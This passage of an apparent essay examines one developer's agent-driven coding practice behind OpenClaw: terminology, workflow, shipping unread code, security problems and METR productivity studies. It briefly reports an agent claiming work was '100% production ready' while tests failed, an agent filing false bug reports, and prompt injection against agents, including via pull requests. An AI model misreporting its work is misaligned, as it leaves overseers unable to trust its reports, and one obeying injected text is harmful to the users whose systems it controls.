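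"Agentic engineering" isn't a precise name, though. "Agentic" describes the tool, and Karpathy was already using Cursor's agent when he coined "vibe coding". Only the word "engineering" suggests care, and a careless programmer can use it as easily as a careful one. Business Insider's explanation, as summarized by Briefly, didn't mention care. It described vibe coding as people prompting AI to write code, and agentic engineering as agents writing the code themselves. By that definition, someone could become an agentic engineer by installing a different program. If the name becomes popular enough, it may lose its meaning, as "vibe coding" did, and make careless work sound careful. Fowler's term "agentic programming" also covers reviewed work, and it implies less about the person doing it.

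The O'Reilly writer would use "AI-driven development" for the whole range of coding with AI and keep the narrower names for its parts. The term is modeled on "test-driven development", an established method in which programmers write the tests before the code. The writer argues that the phrase suggests discipline, and that across the whole range the AI generates the code and a human owns the result. However, in test-driven development the tests guide the work, so "AI-driven development" sounds as if the AI is in charge, which is the opposite of what the writer wants to say. The name would be a more dignified replacement for "vibe coding" in the broad sense, but it covers both reviewed and unreviewed code, so a client could not tell from it whether anyone had checked the software.

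### Whether the term will fade

In *"Vibe coding" is the new "Internet dating"* (2026), Joe Marshall, a developer in Austin, Texas, expects the stigma around the term to fade on its own. He recalls that in the early 2000s people whispered about "Internet dating" or admitted it reluctantly to their families, because it seemed desperate. Once apps became the normal way to meet someone, people went back to saying "dating". Marshall thinks that all coding will soon involve AI and that people will simply call it "coding", so "vibe coding" will sound as quaint as "Internet dating" does now.

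This is plausible for the broad sense of "vibe coding". Once nearly all programmers use AI, they will have little reason to mention it or be ashamed of it. Steinberger would then get what he wants without anyone agreeing on a new name.

The narrow sense is more likely to last, because people who rely on a program will still care whether anyone has reviewed it, even if an AI wrote every line. "Internet dating" described how a couple had met, which stopped being interesting once most couples met that way. Review would matter less if agents became so reliable that it rarely found anything. Marshall points to an article about vibe coding and agentic coding becoming worryingly similar, and Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, had noticed the same thing in his own work.

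## The working method Steinberger says takes practice

Steinberger had described his working method well before he called "vibe coding" a slur. He wrote two long essays about it in late 2025, *Just Talk To It* in October and *What Changed Since May* in December, and explained it again to Fridman in February. The method is a conversation with the agent. He picks a task, discusses it, asks whether the agent has questions, and lets it build. He watches for signs of trouble, has the agent test its work, and keeps the change or asks for a different one.

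Most of these steps take only a few words. According to Stellar Moments, practice has given him a gut feeling for which prompts will work, how long they will take, and when a failure points to a flaw in the program's design.

### Choosing a task and discussing it

Before starting a change, Steinberger estimates how long it will take and how many files it will touch, which he calls its "blast radius". He can run several small changes at once, or one large change with a few small ones. Two large changes get tangled, so he can't easily save them separately or undo just one. A beginner has nothing to base the estimate on, so adding a login system may seem no bigger than adding a button.

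He also has to decide whether a feature should exist. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that because agents make features so easy to add, he thinks hard about what belongs in OpenClaw itself, what could be an optional plug-in and what to refuse. In December he listed other decisions he still found hard, such as which existing software to build on and what should run on a server. Someone who has never built software may not know that these choices exist, and the agent may make them without mentioning it.

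Agents tend to start coding immediately. Claude Code has a "plan mode" that stops the agent from editing files until the user approves a plan, but Steinberger thinks this is a workaround for older models. He tells Codex "let's discuss" or "give me options", and it waits. He pastes in web pages and rough ideas and has Codex read the relevant code. In October, Steinberger wrote that for a tricky feature he also had a slower, stronger model criticise the plan, which improved it "surprisingly often". When he is satisfied with the plan, he types "build".

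In the discussion, he mainly tells the agent where to look. In one prompt, he told Codex to look at VibeTunnel and handle another app's update notes the same way. That was enough because he remembered solving that problem before, whereas a new programmer has no earlier projects to point to.

Experienced programmers are more likely to give agents too many orders. Steinberger told Fridman that many people who struggle try too hard to impose their own way of doing things. He doesn't even change the names an agent picks for parts of the code, because the next agent will probably search for the same obvious names.

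### Why he asks the agent for questions

According to TeamDay, Steinberger always asks the agent "Do you have any questions?" before letting it build. An agent starts each session with no knowledge of the project and can't take in all the code of a large project at once. Training also pushes models to solve a problem straight away, so when a request leaves something open, they make a default assumption and carry on. Osmani (2026) writes in *Loop Engineering* that an agent will fill any gap in the user's intent "with a confident guess".

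Some of these assumptions are out of date because models are trained on a lot of old code. Claude Sonnet 4.0, for example, needed instructions on the latest version of Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages. Newer models didn't need these instructions, so Steinberger deleted them.

Other assumptions concern what the user wants. Suppose a shop owner asks for a button that deletes a customer's account. The agent can read the code to find out where the program stores accounts, but the code may not show whether the owner has to keep old invoices for tax purposes. If the agent guesses wrong, the button will still seem to work.

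The person has to recognise which questions the agent can answer by reading the code. Steinberger told Fridman that he often only skims the agent's questions, decides it could answer them all itself, and tells it to read more code. This usually works, and if it doesn't, the agent asks again. But he knows roughly what the code contains. A beginner who copied him might also dismiss the question about invoices. It is safer for beginners to copy Fridman, who reads the questions even when he doesn't answer them, because they show him what the agent hasn't understood.

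Steinberger also keeps a file of written instructions for the agents. By October 2025 it was about 800 lines long and covered such things as naming, testing and database changes. Codex wrote the file, adding a note whenever something went wrong, and Steinberger called the result "organizational scar tissue". His short prompts therefore rely on a lot of background that someone who copied only the prompts would not have.

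### Building, watching and testing

Once Codex starts building, it may work for 20 minutes or for several hours. Steinberger uses the time to talk to other agents. He told Fridman he runs four to ten, depending on how hard the tasks are and how much he has slept. One might build a large feature while others fix small bugs or write documentation. When he was new to this, he sometimes typed a request into the wrong project's window, and the agent spent 20 minutes trying to make sense of it.

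While the agents work, he watches the text they produce and how long they take. If a task takes longer than he expected, he presses Escape, asks for the status, and then helps the agent, stops it or lets it continue. A delay often means the program's structure makes the feature hard to add, or that he has misunderstood something.

In December Steinberger used this to answer critics who argued that people have to write code themselves to notice bad architecture. His answer is reasonable for someone who can estimate how long a job should take, but someone who can't may interrupt an agent that is working properly, since Codex sometimes reads files for 10 or 15 minutes before writing anything.

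After each feature, Steinberger asks the agent to write tests in the same session, while it still has the relevant code in view. This often uncovers a bug. He also asks whether there are enough tests, and the agent may then name a case it missed. But he concedes that AI is generally bad at writing good tests, so a person still has to think about what could go wrong.

One reason Steinberger stopped using Claude Code as his main tool was that it would report its work as "100% production ready" while tests were failing. A beginner can easily trust such a message and, without looking at the tests, miss the failures.

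If Steinberger doesn't like a result, he tells the agent what to change and rarely goes back to the earlier version. He saves finished work straight to the project's main version, though he warns that this wouldn't suit a bigger team.

Karpathy's vibe coder also kept prompting until a problem went away, so this part of the method does not require much skill. But Steinberger then asks the agent what it can refactor (reorganise without changing what the code does). By then the agent has run into the awkward parts of the program and can often suggest improvements. In October 2025 he was spending about a fifth of his time on refactoring.

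He told Fridman that it took him a long time to learn to do this. He thinks people who neglect it make their projects harder and harder for agents to work on, and then complain that the AI company has made its model worse.

### The agentic trap

Steinberger's graph of how programmers learn to use agents starts and ends with short prompts and has the agentic trap in the middle. People in the trap spend their time improving their setup and feel more productive, but they aren't. He thinks almost every engineer goes through a phase of building their own tools, because it is fun and agents have made it easy.

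He did it too, and among other things wrote five connectors that let agents use outside services through a standard called MCP. Steinberger now thinks most of them should be ordinary command-line programs, because an agent has to load a description of each connector before it can do anything. GitHub's connector alone took up about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and price usage.

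Steinberger keeps up to ten ordinary copies of a project, numbered 1 to 10, so that agents can work without getting in each other's way. Many programmers instead use worktrees, a feature of the version-control program Git that gives each agent a separate folder and its own version of the code. He tried them but found it faster to run one copy of his website and test several changes on it together. Willison also made fresh copies instead of using worktrees.

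Steinberger also avoids systems that hand out work to agents automatically. In December he wrote that these would not help him much because he is usually the bottleneck. He rarely knows exactly what he wants until he has tried an early version, so he has no complete plan to give such a system.

The graph puts "8 agents at same time" at the height of the trap, which confused a commenter on Hacker News because Steinberger runs about that many himself. But he talks to each agent directly, whereas people in the trap build systems in which agents pass work to one another. He still finds switching between projects tiring and can only do it at home, in silence.

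His prompts also got shorter partly because the models improved. He used to dictate long prompts to Claude, but Codex read more of the code on its own and needed less explanation. Someone who started with Codex might never have needed the long prompts, so the return to short ones is weak evidence of skill.

His short prompts are also hard to tell from a beginner's. He sometimes gives Codex a screenshot and the words "fix padding", and Karpathy's original description of vibe coding included almost the same request. Steinberger differs from a beginner in what he knows before he types the prompt and what he checks afterwards. A programmer who saw only the prompt could reasonably call it vibe coding without meaning it as an insult.

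### Rebuilding a pull request

OpenClaw had received more than 2,000 pull requests by February 2026. Steinberger starts a review by asking Codex whether it understands what the contributor was trying to do. He told Fridman that nearly all the pull requests come from people who want to fix a bug or add a feature.

Suppose a user keeps getting every reminder twice in Telegram and sends in code that deletes the second copy. Codex explains that the user wants to stop the duplicates. Steinberger asks whether this is the best fix, and the usual answer is "not really". He then points Codex to parts of the program it has not read. There it might find that two parts of OpenClaw both send each reminder. The user's code would then only hide the fault in Telegram, and people on WhatsApp and Discord would still get duplicates.

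He and Codex then discuss a better solution, such as sending all reminders from one place. He also asks whether a larger refactor would improve it further, and decides whether to do that now or later. Usually he does it now, because refactoring takes little effort with agents, even though it may break other pull requests waiting for review. Codex then builds the new version, which solves the contributor's problem without using their code.

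This is why he calls pull requests "prompt requests". He mainly wants contributors to describe the problem clearly. A pull request can take him longer than a good written description would, because he doesn't trust strangers' code and has to check it for anything malicious.

This process can fail if Codex agrees too easily. If Steinberger asked about the wrong part of the program, Codex might still agree and suggest a change there. He says Codex pushes back on silly requests more than Claude did, but he also relies on his own knowledge of how OpenClaw works. A beginner would find it harder to tell a good suggestion from one that only sounds plausible.

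Steinberger also asked contributors to include the prompts they had used, and told Fridman that "very, very few actually cared". He wanted the prompts because they show how much care a person took. A prompt history might show that someone had pasted in an error message and accepted the first fix. Prompt length would be a poor guide, though, since his own history would include prompts as short as "fix padding".

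### From conversations to loops

On 7 June 2026, Steinberger posted a "monthly reminder" telling people to design loops instead of prompting agents themselves. The post had 8.5 million views when a16z's *Knowing When to Stop* reproduced it.

A loop is a recurring process that gives agents work without a person typing each instruction. According to TechSpot, Steinberger described a loop in which Codex runs every five minutes, maintains his projects and assigns work to several sessions at once. He can still redirect the sessions.

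Osmani describes a loop that runs every morning. It changes who does each part of the work:

| Part of the work | Steinberger's conversations | Osmani's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Steinberger decides | An agent looks through failed tests, open issues and recent changes |
| Giving background | He tells the agent where to look | The agent reads notes prepared in advance |
| Watching | He steps in if the work takes too long | Nobody has to watch |
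| Checking | He asks for tests and tries the program | A second agent reviews the work, using the notes and existing tests |
| Finishing | He keeps the change or asks for another | The loop opens a pull request, or refers the problem to a person |

The June advice is hard to reconcile with what Steinberger told Fridman in February. He said then that he didn't think automating the whole process worked, because the software would lack "style, love, that human touch". The two positions are compatible if loops are for maintenance. The loop he described was for maintaining projects, and fixing a known bug in a finished program requires less experimenting than creating a new program. But he didn't limit the advice to maintenance in his post.

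Osmani's loop also uses worktrees, which Steinberger had given up, and agents that work under other agents, which he had told readers in October not to waste time on. Some of the people he thought were in the agentic trap may just have adopted these methods early.

In a conversation, Steinberger can try a feature and notice that it feels wrong, but a loop's designer has to define in advance how an agent should recognise a good result. a16z argues that a loop is only as good as whatever checks its work. Osmani, who is interested in loops but sceptical, warns that an unattended loop also makes mistakes with nobody watching, and that people still have to confirm the code works. A beginner who has not learned to spot an agent's mistakes in conversation is poorly prepared to design a system that will catch them.

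### Tokens and money

In October 2026, on stage with Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, at a conference in San Francisco, Steinberger said that he had used about $10 million worth of tokens in the previous month. 金融界's *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体* (2026) reports that investors covered the cost.

The audience was surprised, and he added that "not all of that is useful" (ClawBeat, *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month*, 2026). According to the headline of *Le créateur d'OpenClaw a déclaré avoir brûlé 10 millions de dollars*, much of the use was unproductive, which is a stronger claim than his.

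A year earlier, Steinberger was paying about $1,000 a month for four OpenAI subscriptions and one from Anthropic. The new figure is 10,000 times as high, but that overstates the increase in his use. He estimated that his subscription tokens would have cost five to ten times as much if bought individually. If the $10 million is based on those prices, his use rose by a factor of 1,000 to 2,000.

Few people could work on this scale. Ten million dollars a month would pay 600 programmers earning $200,000 a year. Knecht pointed out that not everyone in the room had Steinberger's almost unlimited budget, and Steinberger has called himself "the man with unlimited tokens". He can afford to have agents try many things and throw most of them away, which would be foolish for someone paying the bill. For people with less money, he suggested that a loop could run once an hour or once a day. Osmani warns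 that advice about agents can depend heavily on a person's token budget.

But the conversational method doesn't depend on OpenAI's money. Steinberger was already using it in 2025, when he paid for his own subscriptions, and OpenClaw became famous before he joined the company. Even so, $1,000 a month is a lot for a hobby, and the Hacker News commenter thought learning to write the code oneself might take no more effort.

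Cheaper subscriptions can also make the tools seem worse than they are. Steinberger told Fridman that people who paid $200 a month for Claude Code sometimes tried Codex on a $20 plan, got a slower version and judged Codex by it. He recommended using a new model for a week before forming an opinion. His own work since joining OpenAI is also a poor guide to what practice alone can achieve, because he has had almost no limit on tokens.

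### What the output figures measure

Steinberger's GitHub profile shows nearly 90,000 contributions for the year, an average of about 250 a day. Most GitHub contributions are commits, which are saved sets of changes. Fridman said Steinberger made 6,600 commits in January 2026.

His method makes these numbers especially high. His agents save their work in many small commits, and he usually adds it straight to the main version of a project, where GitHub counts it. If a feature is wrong, he corrects it with another change instead of undoing the first, so both can add to the total and give him a higher count than a programmer who got the feature right in one commit.

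The amount of code is no better a measure of quality. In October 2025 Steinberger was working alone on a project of about 300,000 lines. Another commenter on Hacker News guessed that a person could have written it in 20,000, but cited no evidence from the code. If the guess were right, most of those lines would be unnecessary, and agents would still have to search through them whenever they made a change.

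## Shipping code without reading it

Steinberger ships most of his code without reading it, which is what "vibe coding" means in the narrow sense. The term therefore seems to describe his work accurately, even though he calls it a slur.

Steinberger is open about shipping code he hasn't read. His January 2026 interview with Gergely Orosz, who runs the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, is titled with a quote from him, "I ship code I don't read". In the transcript on Versolexis, he describes his latest blog post as "a confession that I ship code unread". He also told Orosz that he didn't like the term "vibe coding", a month before he called it a slur. In February he explained the habit to Huet by saying that "most code is boring", a line Chandonnet quotes in *OpenClaw creator says 'vibe coding' has become a slur*.

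Boring code, for him, is "plumbing", which takes data from one place, changes its format, stores it and later shows it to the user. He does care about how a program is organised. On the day he spoke to Orosz, he was trying to finish a 15,000-line change that turned OpenClaw's features into plug-ins, and he had not read all of that either.

Steinberger made a more limited claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said anyone who read his blog post closely would see that he skips only the boring parts of the code, and that he has to read and review code that touches the database. Even so, he thinks most code is boring, so for much of the day, not only after 3 a.m., he is vibe coding in the narrow sense.

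Karpathy, though, had also let his throwaway program grow beyond what he could follow. Steinberger says he understands how OpenClaw fits together, and many people depend on it. So whether "vibe coding" is unfair to him depends on how well he checks the code in other ways.

### Boring code can still do harm

Dull code can still do a lot of damage if it is wrong. Steinberger's other example of boring code is the alignment of a button, where a mistake is harmless and easy to see. But he also told Orosz that OpenClaw mostly moves text around and that "nothing in there is really difficult". Some of that text comes from chat apps, where strangers can also write, and goes to an agent that may control the owner's computer. The code that checks who sent a message might be only a few tedious lines, but a mistake in it could let a stranger give the agent orders. The payment bug in Karpathy's MenuGen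 was also in plumbing.

His exception for database code suggests that he considers the risk. But he has to decide which code is boring before he has read it. If he asks an agent for a new button, it may also change how the program saves data.

### The mental model

Steinberger told Orosz that he doesn't understand the code line by line, "but I'm the architect". Instead of reading the code, he relies on a mental model of the program's parts, what each one does and how data moves between them.

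Two of his own stories show how such a model can fail. His Twitter tool became slow while he was building it, and he couldn't work out why. The cause was code that ran inside the database whenever the program saved certain records. It was in a single file, under a name that was hard to search for, and the agent had missed it. Steinberger found it when he finally asked whether saving had any side effects. He tells this as a story about asking the right question, and he did need to know that databases can behave this way. But his model of the program didn't include this code, and he only found out because the program slowed down.

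The other story is about the night he put his agent in a public Discord channel. He shut it down and went to bed, and according to TeamDay he woke to find it had answered 800 messages. He had forgotten that his Mac was set to restart the program within five seconds if it stopped.

Programmers also forget code they have read, so reading might not have helped in either case. But reading code is one way to discover that a mental model of it is wrong, and Steinberger has mostly stopped doing it.

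He keeps his mental model up to date partly by watching the agents work. He told Orosz that he sees "the code flying by" and notices when it looks messy or the agent objects to his request. He can catch an agent rebuilding the wrong part of the program this way. He is much less likely to notice that it has left out a permission check, because the remaining code may look tidy.

He also runs up to ten agents at once, so he can't watch everything. He told Orosz that he had made 600 commits in a single day, which is one every 96 seconds, assuming a 16-hour day.

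### Tests

Before Steinberger accepts a change, the agent runs checks on his computer that the agents collectively call the "gate". A linter looks for common errors, then the agent builds the program and runs all its tests. If everything passes, the change goes into the main version, which he admits sometimes "slips a little bit".

He gave Orosz an example of how this can replace reading the code. OpenClaw's Mac app could not find a server that another part of the project could. Mac apps are awkward to debug, so he told the agent to build a small command-line program that ran the same code, and to keep trying until it worked. An hour later the agent reported a wrong setting and a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. Steinberger saw no need to look at the fix, saying "I trust the validation loop".

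That was reasonable because he started with a fault he could see, and the agent could check whether it was gone. He might have learned less from reading the code, since race conditions are hard to spot that way.

Tests are less useful when nobody knows anything is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a monthly reminder and the agent takes "monthly" to mean every 30 days. If the agent also writes the test, it will probably check for 30 days, and the test will pass. A person reading the code might notice the number.

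Reading code doesn't catch every problem either, as Steinberger found out at PSPDFKit. He had designed the software assuming that a PDF might contain a few hundred links. Then a customer complained that a 50,000-page Bible with more than 100 links on each page took four minutes to open. Steinberger spent about two months redesigning the internal code to handle it. Someone could have read every line of the old code and found no mistake, because it did what he had intended.

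### How an agent differs from an employee

Steinberger's last defence is that managers routinely accept code they haven't read. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he finds agents easy to work with because he used to lead engineering teams. Employees don't write code the way their boss would, he said, and it may not be as good, but it moves the project forward. If he had watched over everyone, they would have hated him and the work would have slowed down. If code turns out to be too slow or causes problems, he can have it redone.

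This is a good answer to programmers who reject an agent's code because they would have written it differently, but it is less convincing as a reason for nobody to read the code. A manager who doesn't read a change can often rely on a colleague who has, and at least the person who wrote it knows what is in it. Orosz made a similar comparison with large companies, where passing tests are a sign that "someone thought about it". Passing tests may not show this when an agent writes both the code and the tests.

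Ten people on a team also have different backgrounds, so one may notice what the others missed, whereas ten Codex sessions run on the same model and are likely to miss the same things.

Employees are accountable, too. If a programmer at PSPDFKit had shipped a dangerous bug, Steinberger could have asked for an explanation and, if it kept happening, fired them. That gave programmers a reason to check their work before he saw it. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, although Codex's notes on past mistakes may help it avoid repeating them.

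Steinberger is still responsible for the code he ships. Orosz told him that if he shipped code that took the program down, he would be "on the hook for it", and Steinberger didn't dispute this.

When Steinberger was at PSPDFKit, his co-founder once called at 5 a.m. to say that an airline's planes were grounded because their software was crashing. Steinberger took the airline's app apart and found that the airline had caused the crashes by altering PSPDFKit's code to get around a licence check. Until then, he thought a lawsuit could put the company out of business. OpenClaw is free, and a bad bug in it would mostly hurt the users who have given it access to their email and files. That is a reason to check it more carefully than an ordinary hobby project, even if nobody can sue.

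According to TeamDay, Steinberger trusts the models not to be malicious more than he trusts contributors he has never dealt with. That explains why he reads strangers' code and not the agents', but most bugs are honest mistakes. A pull request can also contain text meant to manipulate the agent that reviews it, so a stranger could get Codex to write malicious code that ends up in OpenClaw.

### Willison's change of habit

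Other careful programmers have also started to skip reading the code. In 2025 Willison's rule for production software was never to add code he couldn't explain to somebody else. In May 2026 he wrote that he no longer reviewed every line his agents produced, even for production. He found it "quite upsetting" that vibe coding and agentic engineering had begun to merge in his own work.

He doesn't read the code mainly because the agents have become reliable. If he asks Claude Code for a routine piece of a web service, one that runs a database query and returns the results in a standard format, he knows it will get it right. He has it add tests and documentation, and leaves the code unread. Then he feels guilty and wonders whether it is responsible to use code he hasn't read.

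Willison made nearly the same comparison as Steinberger. When he worked at larger companies, his team depended on software from other teams. If another team provided an image-resizing service, he read the instructions and used it, and looked at the code only if something went wrong. He now treats agents in much the same way.

But he is less comfortable with the comparison than Steinberger is. The people on the other team had professional reputations to protect, whereas "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" His only reason to trust it is that it has done well so far.

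Willison worries that this record will make him careless. He calls the danger "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People break a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and after a while they stop thinking of it as a rule. Each time Willison skips a review and the code turns out to be fine, he is more likely to skip the next one, even if that review would have caught a serious bug.

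In the post, Willison still calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people, because they are the ones hurt by the bugs. He seems to admit that he sometimes falls short of his own standard, whereas Steinberger thinks the standard is out of date.

Willison also suggests judging software that nobody has read by whether somebody has used it every day for two weeks. A long history, good documentation and plenty of tests used to show that someone had taken care over a project, but he can now produce all three in half an hour. OpenClaw easily meets his standard, since Steinberger and many others use it constantly. But daily use exposes crashes and annoyances better than it exposes security holes.

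### The "vibe slop" warning

Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, two of the programmers who worry most about unread code, helped make OpenClaw possible. Zechner created Pi, the software inside OpenClaw that lets a language model use tools, and Ronacher worked on it with him. Steinberger admires Pi. He told Orosz that he pointed Codex at Pi's code when redesigning OpenClaw around plug-ins, and that the result was "insanely good".

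Mims (2026) interviewed the pair for The Wall Street Journal in *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*. Both use AI for drudge work and aren't against it, but they complain that companies' speed now will lead to outages, security holes and code that is hard to change later. Zechner said software was already "very, very buggy compared to before".

Most of their evidence is anecdotal. Zechner's main example is Claude Code, which he called one of the most broken programs he had ever used because the screen flickered, it used a lot of memory and it kept gaining features. He blamed Anthropic's use of AI to build it. Catherine Wu, who runs the product, said the screen flickered because the team was moving fast and putting new features first, and that the problem was largely fixed. Both explanations could be true. People wrote buggy software in a hurry long before AI, so we can't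 tell from the flicker how much the AI was to blame.

His other example is closer to Steinberger's way of working. Just before the interview, Zechner had banned a programmer from one of his projects because the programmer's agent kept filing false bug reports. The programmer didn't know it was happening.

Zechner had explained why he expects the problem to grow in a post that Willison quoted in March (*Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, 2026). A person can't write 20,000 lines in a few hours, which limits how many mistakes one person can add in a day, but a group of agents has no such limit. This is a stronger argument than the flickering screen because it holds even if agents make no more mistakes per line than people do.

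Asking people to read everything would not fully solve this. When a machine is usually right, people tend to accept its output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Reviewers also get tired, and pay less attention to the five-thousandth line of the day than to the first. A speaker at AI Engineer (2026) said that a team's reviewers could more or less keep up when writing code was slow, but now they can't.

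Some employers have responded by adding review. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a new requirement for senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior ones. This makes someone accountable for each change, but gives senior engineers more to read. Steinberger could fairly reply that a tired person skimming thousands of lines may catch fewer problems than a good set of tests.

The article has no response from Steinberger, but it does quote Rohan Varma, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, where Steinberger now works. Varma said that Codex can check AI-written code by trying out a website as a person would and looking for security problems. For critical systems that serve millions of people, however, he said that OpenAI's engineers are ultimately responsible for reviewing the code. Steinberger doesn't follow that rule for most of his own software. Wu's account of Anthropic was similar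 to Varma's of OpenAI: "The human still has the end responsibility."

### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw, the obvious place to look for the effects of unread code, had security problems from the start. When Steinberger put his agent in the public Discord channel in January, it had full access to his computer. He hadn't yet built a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach, so he had simply told the agent to listen only to him. People tried to trick it with prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an AI will read. The agent mocked them, and Steinberger said his private files stayed private.

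The most serious finding was the web server without a login, which Steinberger had meant for private networks. He first responded that users had ignored his warnings. He later conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it did count as a vulnerability because his settings made it possible to expose the server, and said it took him a while to accept "that's how the game works".

He was right to accept it. Many of OpenClaw's users were beginners, and some asked him what a terminal was. He told them that if they had to ask, they shouldn't be using OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway. A warning in the documentation doesn't protect people who don't read or can't understand it. The software could have refused to run on a public address without a password.

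But the server is weak evidence against shipping unread code. Steinberger knew it had no login and thought that was fine for its purpose, so he would not have learned anything new by reading the code again. A colleague reviewing the design might have asked what would happen if someone put the server online. The case supports involving a second person, which Steinberger could do without reading every line himself.

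Prompt injection affects AI agents in general and nobody has solved it, so it isn't a result of unread code either. OpenClaw makes the consequences worse by giving the agent so much access. Steinberger warned users against cheap models, which are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and added a sandbox and a way to restrict who can talk to the agent. He also arranged for VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that looks for malicious files, to check shared add-ons. One researcher who complained also sent a fix, and Steinberger more or less hired him. He told Fridman that security would be his next focus.

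Critics did blame the way Steinberger built OpenClaw. Dorizzdt (2026), in *The Best Demo You Should Never Ship*, called it the best example of vibe coding working and of why nobody should ship the result. The essay describes sessions that went silent and commands that OpenClaw carried out late or in the wrong order. Late commands are a serious fault in an agent that can send messages and delete files. Dorizzdt attributes these problems to vibe coders working around bugs without understanding them, which slowly makes the program worse. That may be what happened, but the essay doesn't trace any of the problems to particular code. OpenClaw was also about two months old at the time and changing every day, which would make most programs unreliable.

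Orosz was impressed by Steinberger but called OpenClaw a "YOLO" project and told listeners to be somewhat sceptical of his methods. One listener wrote on The Pragmatic Engineer's page that major vulnerabilities were starting to appear, and asked for a sceptical guest who had used the tool in production and had nothing to gain from praising AI.

### OpenClaw 2.0

By the summer OpenClaw was no longer one man's project. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), it had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and included more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all those ever merged into OpenClaw.

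It was also late by the project's standards. OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, and then went nearly seven weeks without any. Hannes Rudolph, community manager of the organization that now runs OpenClaw, writes that the team was growing and the work had outgrown both "the foundation of OpenClaw" and the process for releasing it. The team rebuilt both at once, then took extra time to make sure the update didn't break existing installations.

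The project's growth is enough to explain this, and Rudolph doesn't blame unread code. A design that suits one person and a few helpers often fails with hundreds of contributors, however carefully someone has read the code. The delay also suggests that the team was willing to slow down when users had something to lose.

The release does show how hard it would be to go back to reading everything. If the 16,000 pull requests all arrived during those seven weeks, the project received more than 300 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them would take over 50 hours of work a day, too much for Steinberger alone, though a large team could manage it.

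It also tests his belief that code can always be redone later. In January he told Orosz that OpenClaw had originally assumed one agent and one chat service, and that Codex had changed this in about three hours, when he would have needed two weeks. Rebuilding the foundation in the summer was a much larger job, and the team finished it, so he was right that it could be done. But it took weeks, even with agents and hundreds of contributors, and users had to wait for the fixes.

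## Whether skill changes the results

If programming with AI is a skill, as Steinberger claims, experienced programmers should get more from coding agents than novices do, people should improve as they practise with agents, and these advantages should last as the models get better. Testing this requires studies of larger groups, because Steinberger was an expert programmer before he started programming with AI and his tools kept improving while he worked.

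The guitar comparison also doesn't distinguish programming skill from prompting skill. Programming skill means knowing how software works and how it tends to fail. Prompting skill means knowing how to handle an agent, including how much to tell it, how to divide up a job and when to interrupt. An expert programmer who has never used Codex has no prompting skill, while the Cursor forum user who could barely program claimed to be good at prompting. Steinberger has both skills, so his results don't show how much each contributes.

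### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

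The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Steinberger's main evidence is his own sense that he has improved, but these programmers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

Programmers have much better agents now, so the slowdown measured in the trial is out of date, but its findings about prior experience are still useful. AI slowed the 44 per cent of programmers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others. Nobody clearly got better during the trial either. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result, and the slowdown was similar for people with a few hours of Cursor use and people with nearly 50.

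One programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25 per cent faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, corrected their own reported Cursor use to over 100 hours before the trial. The average effect for the two was roughly zero, but two people are too few to show anything about the effect of practice.

One of the study's authors conceded, in a reply that Willison reproduced, that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial couldn't test. That is a reasonable defence of Steinberger, since few people play the guitar well after 50 hours. The same author pointed out that any future study would face a difficulty because programmers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. AI would then seem to help them more even if they had not become better at using it.

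Programming skill didn't guarantee a benefit from AI in this trial. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the programmers knew best, though the evidence for this is moderate. One programmer said that an agent could not beat the maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Another, using a feature of Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

### METR's second experiment

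METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with newer tools (METR, 2026). It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Neither figure rules out a slowdown, because the range of uncertainty for each extends to tasks taking 9 per cent longer.

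METR thinks the numbers are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

These problems matter particularly for Steinberger's claim because the people most committed to agents were the hardest to study. Participants who did something else while an agent ran, as Steinberger does all day, also struggled to say how long a task had taken.

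*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it calculated a 20 per cent speed-up, which its author did not offer as a best guess.

The improvement among returning programmers fits Steinberger's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they had better agents and several more months to practise.

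In a smaller analysis, METR (2026) compared seven of its technical staff using 5,305 of their Claude Code sessions from January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. Skill may explain some of that gap, but the seven people chose their own tasks, and some tasks suit an agent much better than others. The researcher who did the analysis believes the real gains were substantially lower than these estimates.

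### Experienced programmers and beginners

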